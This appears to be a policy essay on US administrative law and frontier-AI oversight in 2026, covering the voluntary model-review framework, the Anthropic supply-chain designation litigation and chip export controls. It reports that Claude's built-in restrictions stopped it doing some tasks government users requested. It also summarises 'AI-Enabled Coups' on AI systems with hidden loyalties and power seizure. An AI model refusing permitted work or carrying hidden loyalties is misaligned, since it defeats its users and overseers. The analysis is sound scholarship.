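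Yackee and Yackee found no lasting shift to informal documents at the Interior Department, but their counts show how hard such a shift is to measure. One series covered regulations the department published without inviting comments. From 1960, the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote separate hunting and fishing regulations for each wildlife refuge every year, and it did not regularly ask for comments on them until 1977. In the early 1980s it decided that writing them every year cost too much and replaced them with standing rules. The Yackees suggest that the Service may have wanted to free staff for its new endangered species rules, which did go through notice and comment. If so, it dropped informal work to make room for formal rules, the opposite of what McGarity described.

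The Service issued many more news releases in the late 1970s, as the ossification thesis would predict, but the number fell to historic lows in the 1980s. The Secretary of the Interior issued twenty or fewer orders a year from the late 1950s, and only about ten a year by 1990. Most of these orders concerned the department's internal organisation, so they could hardly have replaced rules for the public. The totals are also a poor measure of important policies, because they count every document equally, and one letter to a mining company could matter more than a hundred news releases.

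Complaints about informal policymaking are older than hard look review. The law professor David Shapiro objected in 1965 that agencies announced important policies in speeches and press releases. He thought one reason was that agencies expected courts to overturn rules more readily than policies made in other ways. That gives critics of the courts some support. Two years later Charles Luce, under secretary of the Interior, asked Congress to exempt most of the department's work from notice and comment. He said the department made informal policy every day and could not accept the delays. His complaint was about the comment procedure, which would slow an agency down even if no one sued.

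### Federal oversight of frontier models in 2026

The federal government now oversees the most capable AI models almost entirely by informal means. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Under section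 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory license.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department took two models off the market without one. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a directive from the department's export control bureau to Anthropic led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. No one had used export control power to control access to an AI model before. The government first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

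In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news, and the general release followed in July after the administration approved it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just watched what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and the company may also have shared the government's security concerns. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the two events were only two weeks apart, and a developer would have been reckless to ignore the precedent.

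Officials finished the framework by August 1 and briefed a group of companies on it three days later, but they did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said that neither of the last two terms was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies review the models, and a company's own staff may have limited access to its model during the review. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so their developers would avoid a review, but some of these developers fear that customers will prefer models the government seems to have approved.

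Critics who want very different amounts of regulation describe the result in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology policy think tank FAI, called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime as early as June. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used almost the same words, according to Nolan. A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the order's voluntary design but warned that it could become a gatekeeping system that favours established firms.

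The administration has since added voluntary commitments on how companies manage safety. In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

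The companies therefore had about four weeks to find an auditor. A rule requiring auditors would have taken at least eight months, counting only the fixed waiting periods in Mark and Scher's figures. But it would have bound developers that did not sign the accord, and it would have given outsiders a text to read and a duty to cite if a company hired no auditor.

### Who could challenge these steps

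| Step | Possible challenger | Possible ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer | The President lacked the power | The order places duties only on officials |
| Directive to Anthropic | Anthropic | The bureau exceeded its export powers or violated the Constitution | Export law exempts such actions from ordinary review |
| Request to OpenAI | OpenAI | The request was really an order | OpenAI agreed to it |
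| The framework | A developer, or a firm refused trusted-partner status | It is a binding rule that skipped notice and comment, or the refusal was arbitrary | Participation is voluntary and the text is secret |
| Secrecy of the framework | Anyone who asked for the records | The Freedom of Information Act | The Act's exemptions |
| Auditor pledges | Hardly anyone | A company broke its promise | The promise creates no duty to the public |

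The executive order is hard to attack directly because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the President. Under Section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Such clauses are routine and do not stop a company from suing an agency under another law. A challenger would still have to show that the order had injured it. *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (Otto, 2026) describes an August ruling in which the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by states over postal voting directives. The Court held that the disputed sections required and forbade nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch". Government lawyers could make the same argument about an order telling officials to design a voluntary program.

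Anthropic had a much clearer injury, since it lost access to its own market. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind such controls, exempts actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. If the bureau relied on that statute, Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious claim. The controls also ended after 18 days, before most courts would have ruled on anything beyond an emergency request.

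The framework is more open to legal challenge. A developer could argue that officials treat it as binding, whatever they call it, and so were required to publish a proposal and take comments. The Freedom of Information Act also protects people from harm under a rule that an agency was legally required to publish but didn't, unless they actually knew its terms. The companies at the August briefing knew at least some of the framework's terms, so this protection would mainly help companies that officials left out. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the framework.

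Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it considers authoritarian uses of government power, asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and sued on September 1 after receiving nothing. It chose this route because it was the only one that does not require a direct injury from the framework. It wrote in its complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." If it wins, it will get documents, but someone else will have to use them to challenge the framework itself.

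The government answered on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. The first exemption is surprising because an official told reporters in August that being unclassified was no reason to broadcast the framework to everyone, though part of the document may be classified. The exemption for internal documents usually does not cover a policy that an agency has adopted and applies, so the government may have to argue that the framework does not work as law.

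That argument matches the administration's general defence that companies take part by choice and the President has expressly ruled out licensing. The administration presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences without burdening developers. Some secrecy makes sense on that account, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help people evade it and because developers hand over valuable trade secrets. But Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified tests or thresholds. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials kept the rules private for national security, to avoid outside comment or for some other reason.

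Courts may have even less to review if decisions move closer to the President. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office. But Congress has some influence that courts lack. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July for companies and agencies to share information about software flaws, relies on liability protections that expire unless Congress renews them. Protect Democracy recounts that a senior official admitted the effort would be in trouble without them.

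### Whether fear of courts explains the informality

Congress had not passed a statute giving any agency power to license frontier models, which gave the administration a simple reason not to write a rule. After *West Virginia v. EPA*, a court would probably have struck down a licensing rule based on an older, vaguer law, even if the agency had explained it perfectly. Judges may well have influenced the decision by holding the executive to the powers Congress gave it, but the ossification thesis blames their demands for evidence and reasons. A gentler arbitrary-and-capricious test would not have supplied the missing statute, so these events do not prove that strict review drives officials to act informally.

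Speed is another explanation. The President gave officials 60 days to design the framework. White House review of a proposed rule can by itself take longer than that. The export directive took effect within hours.

The bureau's directive to Anthropic is the best evidence against the idea that officials were avoiding hard look review. If the bureau used the export control statute, the exemption from that review would have covered a general rule as well as an order to one company. The bureau wrote privately to Anthropic even though publishing a rule for all models with dangerous cyber capabilities would have carried no more litigation risk. Urgency explains that choice better than litigation risk does, although the exemption might still have attracted officials to export law in the first place.

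The order's drafting history suggests that the White House bargained with industry. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. An administration that dislikes regulation and wants developers' cooperation would probably have preferred a negotiated arrangement whatever the standard of judicial review.

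English courts generally examine regulators' reasoning less closely than American courts do, but Britain, like the United States, has no statute requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' cooperation, and in July it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Nolan notes. Both countries therefore have voluntary testing, even though their courts differ. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the lack of a statute matters more than how closely courts review regulators' decisions.

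The government's legal advice could help separate the causes. The records it withheld include a draft of the executive order from May 24, which the index describes as including a discussion of legal authorities. The advice would support the ossification thesis considerably if the lawyers thought the power existed but expected a court to reject the evidence, but not if they warned that no statute supported a mandatory scheme. Even a full release might not settle the question, since government lawyers mention the risk of a lawsuit in almost everything they write.

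A new law may provide a better test of whether fear of the courts explains the present informality. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, including the MONITOR Act with its licensing scheme, that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. If one passed and the regulator wrote public rules, the lack of a statute would look like the main cause of the informality. If the regulator had clear authority and enough staff but still relied on private requests, fear of the courts would become a more plausible explanation, although officials might simply have grown used to secrecy.

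Researchers could also improve on the Interior study by tracking hazards instead of documents. They could list the hazards that an agency's staff considered serious, record whether the agency dealt with each by rule, guidance, enforcement case or private agreement, and compare its choices before and after it lost a major court case. Comparison with a similar agency that had not lost such a case would show the effect of other pressures at the time. Private agreements matter most for AI, but they would be the hardest to find.

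## The argument that strong review prevents abuse of regulatory power

Most of the dispute over ossification is about whether courts obstruct officials who are trying to write good safety rules. Defenders of strong review worry about officials with other aims. Suppose the imagined AI regulator refuses to let a developer release a model and explains that the model failed its hacking test. The refusal may be right, the staff may have misread the results, or the head of the agency may have ordered the refusal because the developer's chief executive had criticised the President. The developer would receive much the same letter in each case, and cannot find out the real reason unless somebody can make the agency produce its evidence.

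### Kinds of abuse

Regulatory abuse means using regulatory power for ends the law does not allow. An AI regulator could do this in several ways:

- Retaliation: it punishes a developer for its public statements, its political donations or a lawsuit.
- Favouritism: it clears an ally's models in a week and takes six months over a rival's similar ones.
- Entrenchment: it writes a testing rule so expensive that only the established developers can comply, in order to protect them.
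- Overreach: it uses a power for something the statute does not cover, such as threatening to block a model's release unless the developer changes how the model answers questions about an election.

Honest error can harm a firm as much as abuse can, but the two differ in the official's purpose. Overreach is the hardest case to classify because officials often misread statutes in good faith. It becomes abuse when they know they lack the power or don't care whether they have it.

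Purpose is hard to prove, and American law gives a challenger two routes, one of which is a First Amendment claim. Judge Rita Lin set out the test for this claim in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The challenger must show that its speech was protected, that the official's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government must then show that it would have acted the same way anyway.

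The other route is the arbitrary-and-capricious test, under which a challenger can win by showing that the agency's reasons were bad, without proving its motive. Courts can also reject a reason as contrived. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said that he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court did not believe him, because the record showed that he had decided to add the question first and looked for a justification afterwards. Hard look review is useful against abuse because judges demand a record of how the agency reached its decision, but producing that record also burdens honest agencies.

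### The argument in steps

The case for strong review as a safeguard has four premises:

1. An AI regulator would hold unusual leverage over a few firms.
2. Some officials will sooner or later misuse it.
3. Courts that review intensively can recognise misuse often enough to matter.
4. When they do, they undo the harm or deter other officials.

The first premise is fairly secure if the regulator can block releases. Only a handful of developers build frontier models, and a lead over rivals may last a few months, so a short delay can erase a developer's lead even if it later wins in court. The developer will also need permission to release future models. It therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulator.

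Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give a reason to think that abuse of regulatory power could do more than financial harm. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers who follow orders and civil servants who keep offices running, and those people can refuse. Advanced AI systems might do enough of this work to make refusal matter much less. The paper describes three dangers: systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside systems that appear neutral, and a small group with sole access to the most capable systems. A regulator that decides who may use a new model directly influences the last danger. An abusive regulator could keep a model from the public while officials went on using it.

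This argument depends on a forecast about what AI systems will be able to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* mostly proposes rules on how governments and developers may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to AI. Courts would matter mainly early on, while officials were still gaining control through orders that looked ordinary, because a group that could govern without anyone's cooperation could also ignore a judgment.

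The second premise doesn't require AI regulators to be worse than other officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court let the NRA sue a former New York financial regulator. According to the NRA's complaint, she had pressed insurers to drop the group and offered to overlook their other violations if they did. These were allegations, but they show how easily a regulator with many powers could trade leniency on one matter for obedience on another.

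### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Events in 2026 directly tested the remaining premises, about what courts can detect and undo. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked for a new clause that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

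On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said that if the company did not agree, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

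The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to apply the label, and that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed a formal designation based on a four-page memorandum written the day before by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract.

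Hegseth used two statutes that must be challenged in different courts. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges to its use go to an ordinary trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the same kind of risk from "any person", and only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

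In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 27 days after the posts. It restored the situation that existed before the posts, but did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the 2018 statute but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war.

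### Opposite answers on nearly the same facts

Judge Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on August 27. But a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), so the exclusion under the 2018 statute stands.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What was under review? | The two posts and the label under the 2010 statute | Exclusion from the department's supply chain under the 2018 statute |
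| Did the statute cover Anthropic? | No, it concerns covert sabotage | Yes |
| Did the evidence support the decision? | No | Yes, amply |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to answer beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

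Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that this was impossible, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but accepted that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was a loss of trust, which Michael linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

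Other parts of the record made the stated reason look contrived. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. From April, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none would, which he repeated in identical letters to six congressional committees. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but it used one by Michael instead.

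The government had a serious case, though. It argued that a military buyer must be able to rely on its tools, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying so publicly. It also pointed out that it kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which would be odd if the statements were the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to two incidents. In one, restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The other was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed executive had asked a question,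 and Amodei had since told the department that he had no objection.

Outside commentators have supported parts of the government's position. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) compares Anthropic to employers with religious objections to covering contraception. On this view, refusing to take part in something may be principled, but it is not speech.

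These arguments justify a decision not to buy Claude, which Lin's orders never prevented. They don't justify making the housing finance agency stop using it, or forbidding a company that sold boots to the army to use it to write advertisements. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial dealings. Its lawyer argued that the court should disregard that part of Hegseth's post on X because he plainly lacked the power to order it. Lin replied that contractors had every reason to take it seriously, and she treated the post as a final agency decision.

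The rulings' results are therefore easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The panel reviewed a narrower action under a differently worded law. It could be lawful for the department to exclude Anthropic from its own systems but unlawful for the President to exclude it from the whole government. But the courts also disagreed about why officials acted and whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and the difference between the statutes cannot explain that. President Trump appointed both judges in the panel's majority and President Biden appointed Lin, although the panel's dissenter, Judge Karen Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

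Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and had no answer by mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's statements described a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

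### What a safety regulator's case would look like

The designation supports the case for intensive review only if a more deferential court might have upheld it. Lin wrote that it failed even under "maximum deference", but the D.C. Circuit majority upheld a closely related decision, and the department's reasons there also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). So a court that is willing to trust the official can uphold a decision with a thin rationale. Only the ban on commercial dealings would clearly have failed under any standard, because nobody could name a law that allowed it.

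Lin's injunction shows why the timing of review can matter as much as how closely a judge reads the record. Without it, Anthropic would have waited six months for relief. In the four weeks before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers had asked the company about the orders, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller developer might have failed before a final ruling.

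The defendant was a military buyer, so the case is a limited guide to how courts would treat a civilian safety regulator. Courts give the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers. They are usually less forgiving when an agency forbids a company to sell its product to anyone, because the agency is then regulating, not buying. Lin relied on this difference when she declined to apply the looser test for government contractors, since the ban on commercial dealings reached far beyond the department's own purchases. An abusive safety regulator should therefore be easier to challenge on this point than Hegseth was.

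Two other things favour the regulator. It would probably cite national security too, because the models it would most want to hold back are those that help people break into networks or build weapons. It might also be more discreet. The President and Hegseth said publicly what they felt about Anthropic before anyone had written a justification. An official who said nothing in public, waited for the developer to make a small mistake in its test report, and then refused the release would leave a court much less evidence of an improper motive.

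A Hungarian radio license shows how this can happen. In 2011 Hungary's Media Council awarded the frequency of Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government, to a little-known rival. Klubrádió sued, won several rulings and stayed on the air. In 2020 the council refused to renew its license because it had been late with reports on its programme quotas. A Budapest court upheld the refusal in February 2021, and the station had to go off the air. To recognise abuse when the stated reason is true, as it was here, judges have to examine how the regulator treated other stations that made the same mistake. That takes more investigation than checking whether the reason is true and lawful.

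For an AI regulator, the equivalent would be a comparison of its decisions. If its records showed that it had cleared four models with worse scores than the one it refused, a court could infer that the score was not the real reason. But with only a handful of developers and a few releases a year, there may be no comparable case, and the regulator could nearly always cite technical differences between models as an excuse. The third premise is most convincing for retaliation by officials who are angry or in a hurry. It is weaker for favouritism, since the favoured firm will not complain, and weakest for entrenchment, where the rule may be well reasoned and the firms it kept out may never have been founded.

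### Judges who defer and officials who carry on

A court can recognise abuse and still fail to stop it. In the April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed a company's finances against a war, a comparison that a company will nearly always lose. The judges could also have considered the harm to other firms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI told her that the measures discouraged debate about the technology's risks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association, argues that contractors now cannot tell what might make them a supply chain risk.

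Courts do not always defer to the government on security, however. In *Hesai Technology*, decided in August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before listing it as a "Chinese military company", according to Lin's account of the ruling. The court sent the designation back to the Pentagon but left it in force, at least for a time.

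Officials may also disobey court rulings. In July 2025 the Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the second Trump administration, and found that officials were accused of defying or evading the court in about a third of them. Those accusations don't prove defiance, and in most of the cases nobody alleged it. The government seems to have largely obeyed Lin's injunction. By the summer it was arguing that Anthropic had suffered little because agencies had not ended its contracts, and Lin replied that they had not done so because of the injunction.

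It is more doubtful that her rulings deterred anyone. The Commerce Department issued its export directive against Anthropic less than three months after the injunction. Officials there may have had a good security reason, but anyone who had learned from the California case that a thin record is dangerous might well have chosen a law exempt from ordinary review. Personal liability also deters little. After the Supreme Court let the rifle association's suit go ahead, an appeals court held that the New York regulator was immune from damages.

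Comparisons between countries give the fourth premise broader support. *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding* (Gibler and Randazzo, 2011) covers 163 countries from 1960 to 2000. Long-established independent courts were associated with a lower risk of sliding towards authoritarian rule, and newly created courts with a higher risk of collapse. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) examines separately whether democracies begin to decline and whether they survive if they do. Only about one in five survived a decline. Democracies whose courts strongly constrained the executive were more likely to avoid a decline and more likely to survive one.

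These results are weaker evidence for hard look review than they seem. The usual index of judicial constraints combines judges' independence with how far the executive respects the constitution and complies with rulings. An executive that does both is already restraining itself, so some of the correlation comes from how the index is defined. The index also does not measure how closely courts examine an agency's evidence. English judges have traditionally been lenient about that and would still score highly. The studies support having an independent judiciary whose orders officials follow, which is possible with either strict or lenient review of technical decisions.

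Courts seem to restrain leaders best when those leaders still depend on other institutions and have not yet had time to replace the judges. In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term, and he left office. In Hungary, the government lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. Hungary's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice both ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Poland's government declined to publish a 2016 ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal.

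### Bagley's attack on procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, disputes much of this reasoning in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He argues that American lawyers defend procedural rules as a way to make the power of unelected officials legitimate and to stop private interests from capturing agencies. He thinks lawyers have accepted both claims with too little evidence and have piled up requirements that keep the government from doing its work.

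Bagley argues that people judge an agency's legitimacy mostly by whether it is competent, prompt and fair. An agency that takes eight years to deal with a known danger loses their trust, however many comments it has answered. He also thinks procedure often makes capture worse, because each hearing, comment period and lawsuit favors whoever can afford to use it, and regulated companies usually can. Wagner's finding that industry dominated the EPA's work on toxic air pollution is consistent with this.

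Much of Bagley's argument carries over to AI. A regulator that took three years to adopt a hacking test would not look legitimate to people whose hospital was shut down by an attack in the meantime. But Bagley is mainly writing about ordinary regulation, where the agency means well and the main danger is delay. His argument is less helpful in the case of an agency that has singled out a target. He would have to show that the procedures that slow well-meaning agencies do little to restrain abusive ones.

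The Anthropic case suggests that even a very modest procedure can be a useful check. If Michael had sent his memorandum to the company a week before the designation, Anthropic could have answered the main ground for calling it a danger by pointing out that it had no access to installed models. Lin based her due process ruling mainly on this lost chance to respond. A week's delay would have done little harm, because the two sides had been negotiating for months and the department gave itself half a year to remove Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless accepted that a hearing after the designation was enough.

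Bagley's objections apply mainly to a duty to answer thousands of public comments on a general rule. They have little force against a right to see the evidence and reply to it, which takes days, requires almost no work from the agency if its facts are sound, and helps a small firm as much as a large one. His critique also leaves open how much procedure hostile officials would respect. Michael's office performed the required assessment in one business day, and Hegseth signed the required statement that no milder measure would suffice. A determined official can complete the required paperwork, so the protection depends on whether someone independent reviews its contents.

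### Who gains power when courts are strict

Strong review shifts power from officials to judges and to whoever can bring a case before them. Anthropic was an exceptionally capable plaintiff. It ran two lawsuits at once, and the D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs supporting the company, including some from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of Anthropic's competitors. The government had one, from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. A start-up with twenty staff would have had trouble finding a lawyer in time. If only rich firms can use the courts, strict review could protect established developers from abuse but leave smaller rivals exposed, which would entrench the largest companies.

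Critics of strong review worry even more about what those companies might do with their freedom. *AI-Enabled Coups* says that heads of AI companies, like heads of state, might seize power, because they may be the first to control the most capable systems and could secretly make widely used models loyal to themselves. A regulator tied up in litigation would be a poor check on these executives. Hegseth made a similar complaint when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The evidence did not support him in that case, but an unelected private company should not be able to decide alone how a democracy defends itself.

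How serious this is depends partly on how many companies can build such systems. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. As long as that is true, the military can choose another product when one company refuses, even if it loses the one it prefers. If a single developer pulled far ahead, its terms of use would begin to look like law, and the case for letting the government overrule it quickly would be much stronger. But an abusive official would also have more to gain, because one threat would be enough to get access to the most capable AI in the country.

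Public and private concentrations of power differ in ways that matter for courts. The government already has police, soldiers and prosecutors, so control over frontier AI would add to powers that no company has. But voters can remove a government and Congress can question it in public, while a company's executives may answer to very few people. Public and private power can also grow together. When an official favours one developer, the two come to depend on each other, and neither has any reason to sue.

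American law handles this last case badly. A developer that is refused permission to release a model can nearly always challenge the refusal in court. Members of the public who think the agency cleared a dangerous model as a favour must first show that the decision injured them in particular, which is difficult before any harm has occurred. If the agency declines to enforce a rule against a friend, courts presume that they may not review the choice, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). A stricter arbitrary-and-capricious test would not remove either obstacle, so it would give more protection to firms that the regulator treats harshly but do little for the public when the regulator is too lenient. Congress could partly correct this by allowing outside groups to challenge a clearance, but that would lead to more lawsuits, some of them from rivals who only want to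 slow a competitor down.

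## Policy reversals with and without court review

Almost nobody can challenge American export controls on AI chips in court. Between 2022 and 2026 the Commerce Department tightened, loosened and then retightened them, and most changes took effect within weeks of the announcement. Rules that courts review change much more slowly, whether a government wants to regulate or deregulate, so close review can also protect a safety rule once it exists.

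### Chip controls since 2022

The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly all of these decisions from ordinary procedure and judicial review, and this exemption may have shielded the June directive to Anthropic. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), leaves out only matters such as civil penalties. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 already exempted the Commerce Department's actions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review.

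The exemption from review probably matters more than the exemption from procedure, because the Administrative Procedure Act already exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from notice and comment. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used that exception to issue rules first and take comments afterwards.

| Decision | Announced | Took effect | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
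| First controls on advanced chips | October 7, 2022 | In stages by October 21 | Chinese military use |
| Wider controls | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | Gaps in the 2022 rules |
| Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | January 13, 2025 | Compliance due from May 15, but never enforced | Security, with easier sales to trusted countries |
| Restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip | April 9, 2025 | At once | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
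| Diffusion rule dropped | May 13, 2025 | At once, with formal repeal on November 19, 2026 | Burdens on companies and strained relations with partners |
| H20 sales allowed again | July 2025 | First licenses in August | Keeping China dependent on American chips |
| Sales of the stronger H200 allowed | December 8, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | Keeping China dependent on American chips |
| Licenses for remote access to chips | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Chinese firms' use of data centers abroad |

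The 2022 controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections. The bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023, and the new rule took effect on November 17. A companion rule on chipmaking equipment took effect the same day, while comments stayed open until December 18, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. No court delayed this fix, but officials took about eleven months after the A800 appeared to announce it.

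The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last week. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect immediately but gave most companies until May 15 to comply. It controlled exports of advanced semiconductors and the weights of some advanced closed models. Nvidia opposed the rule, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

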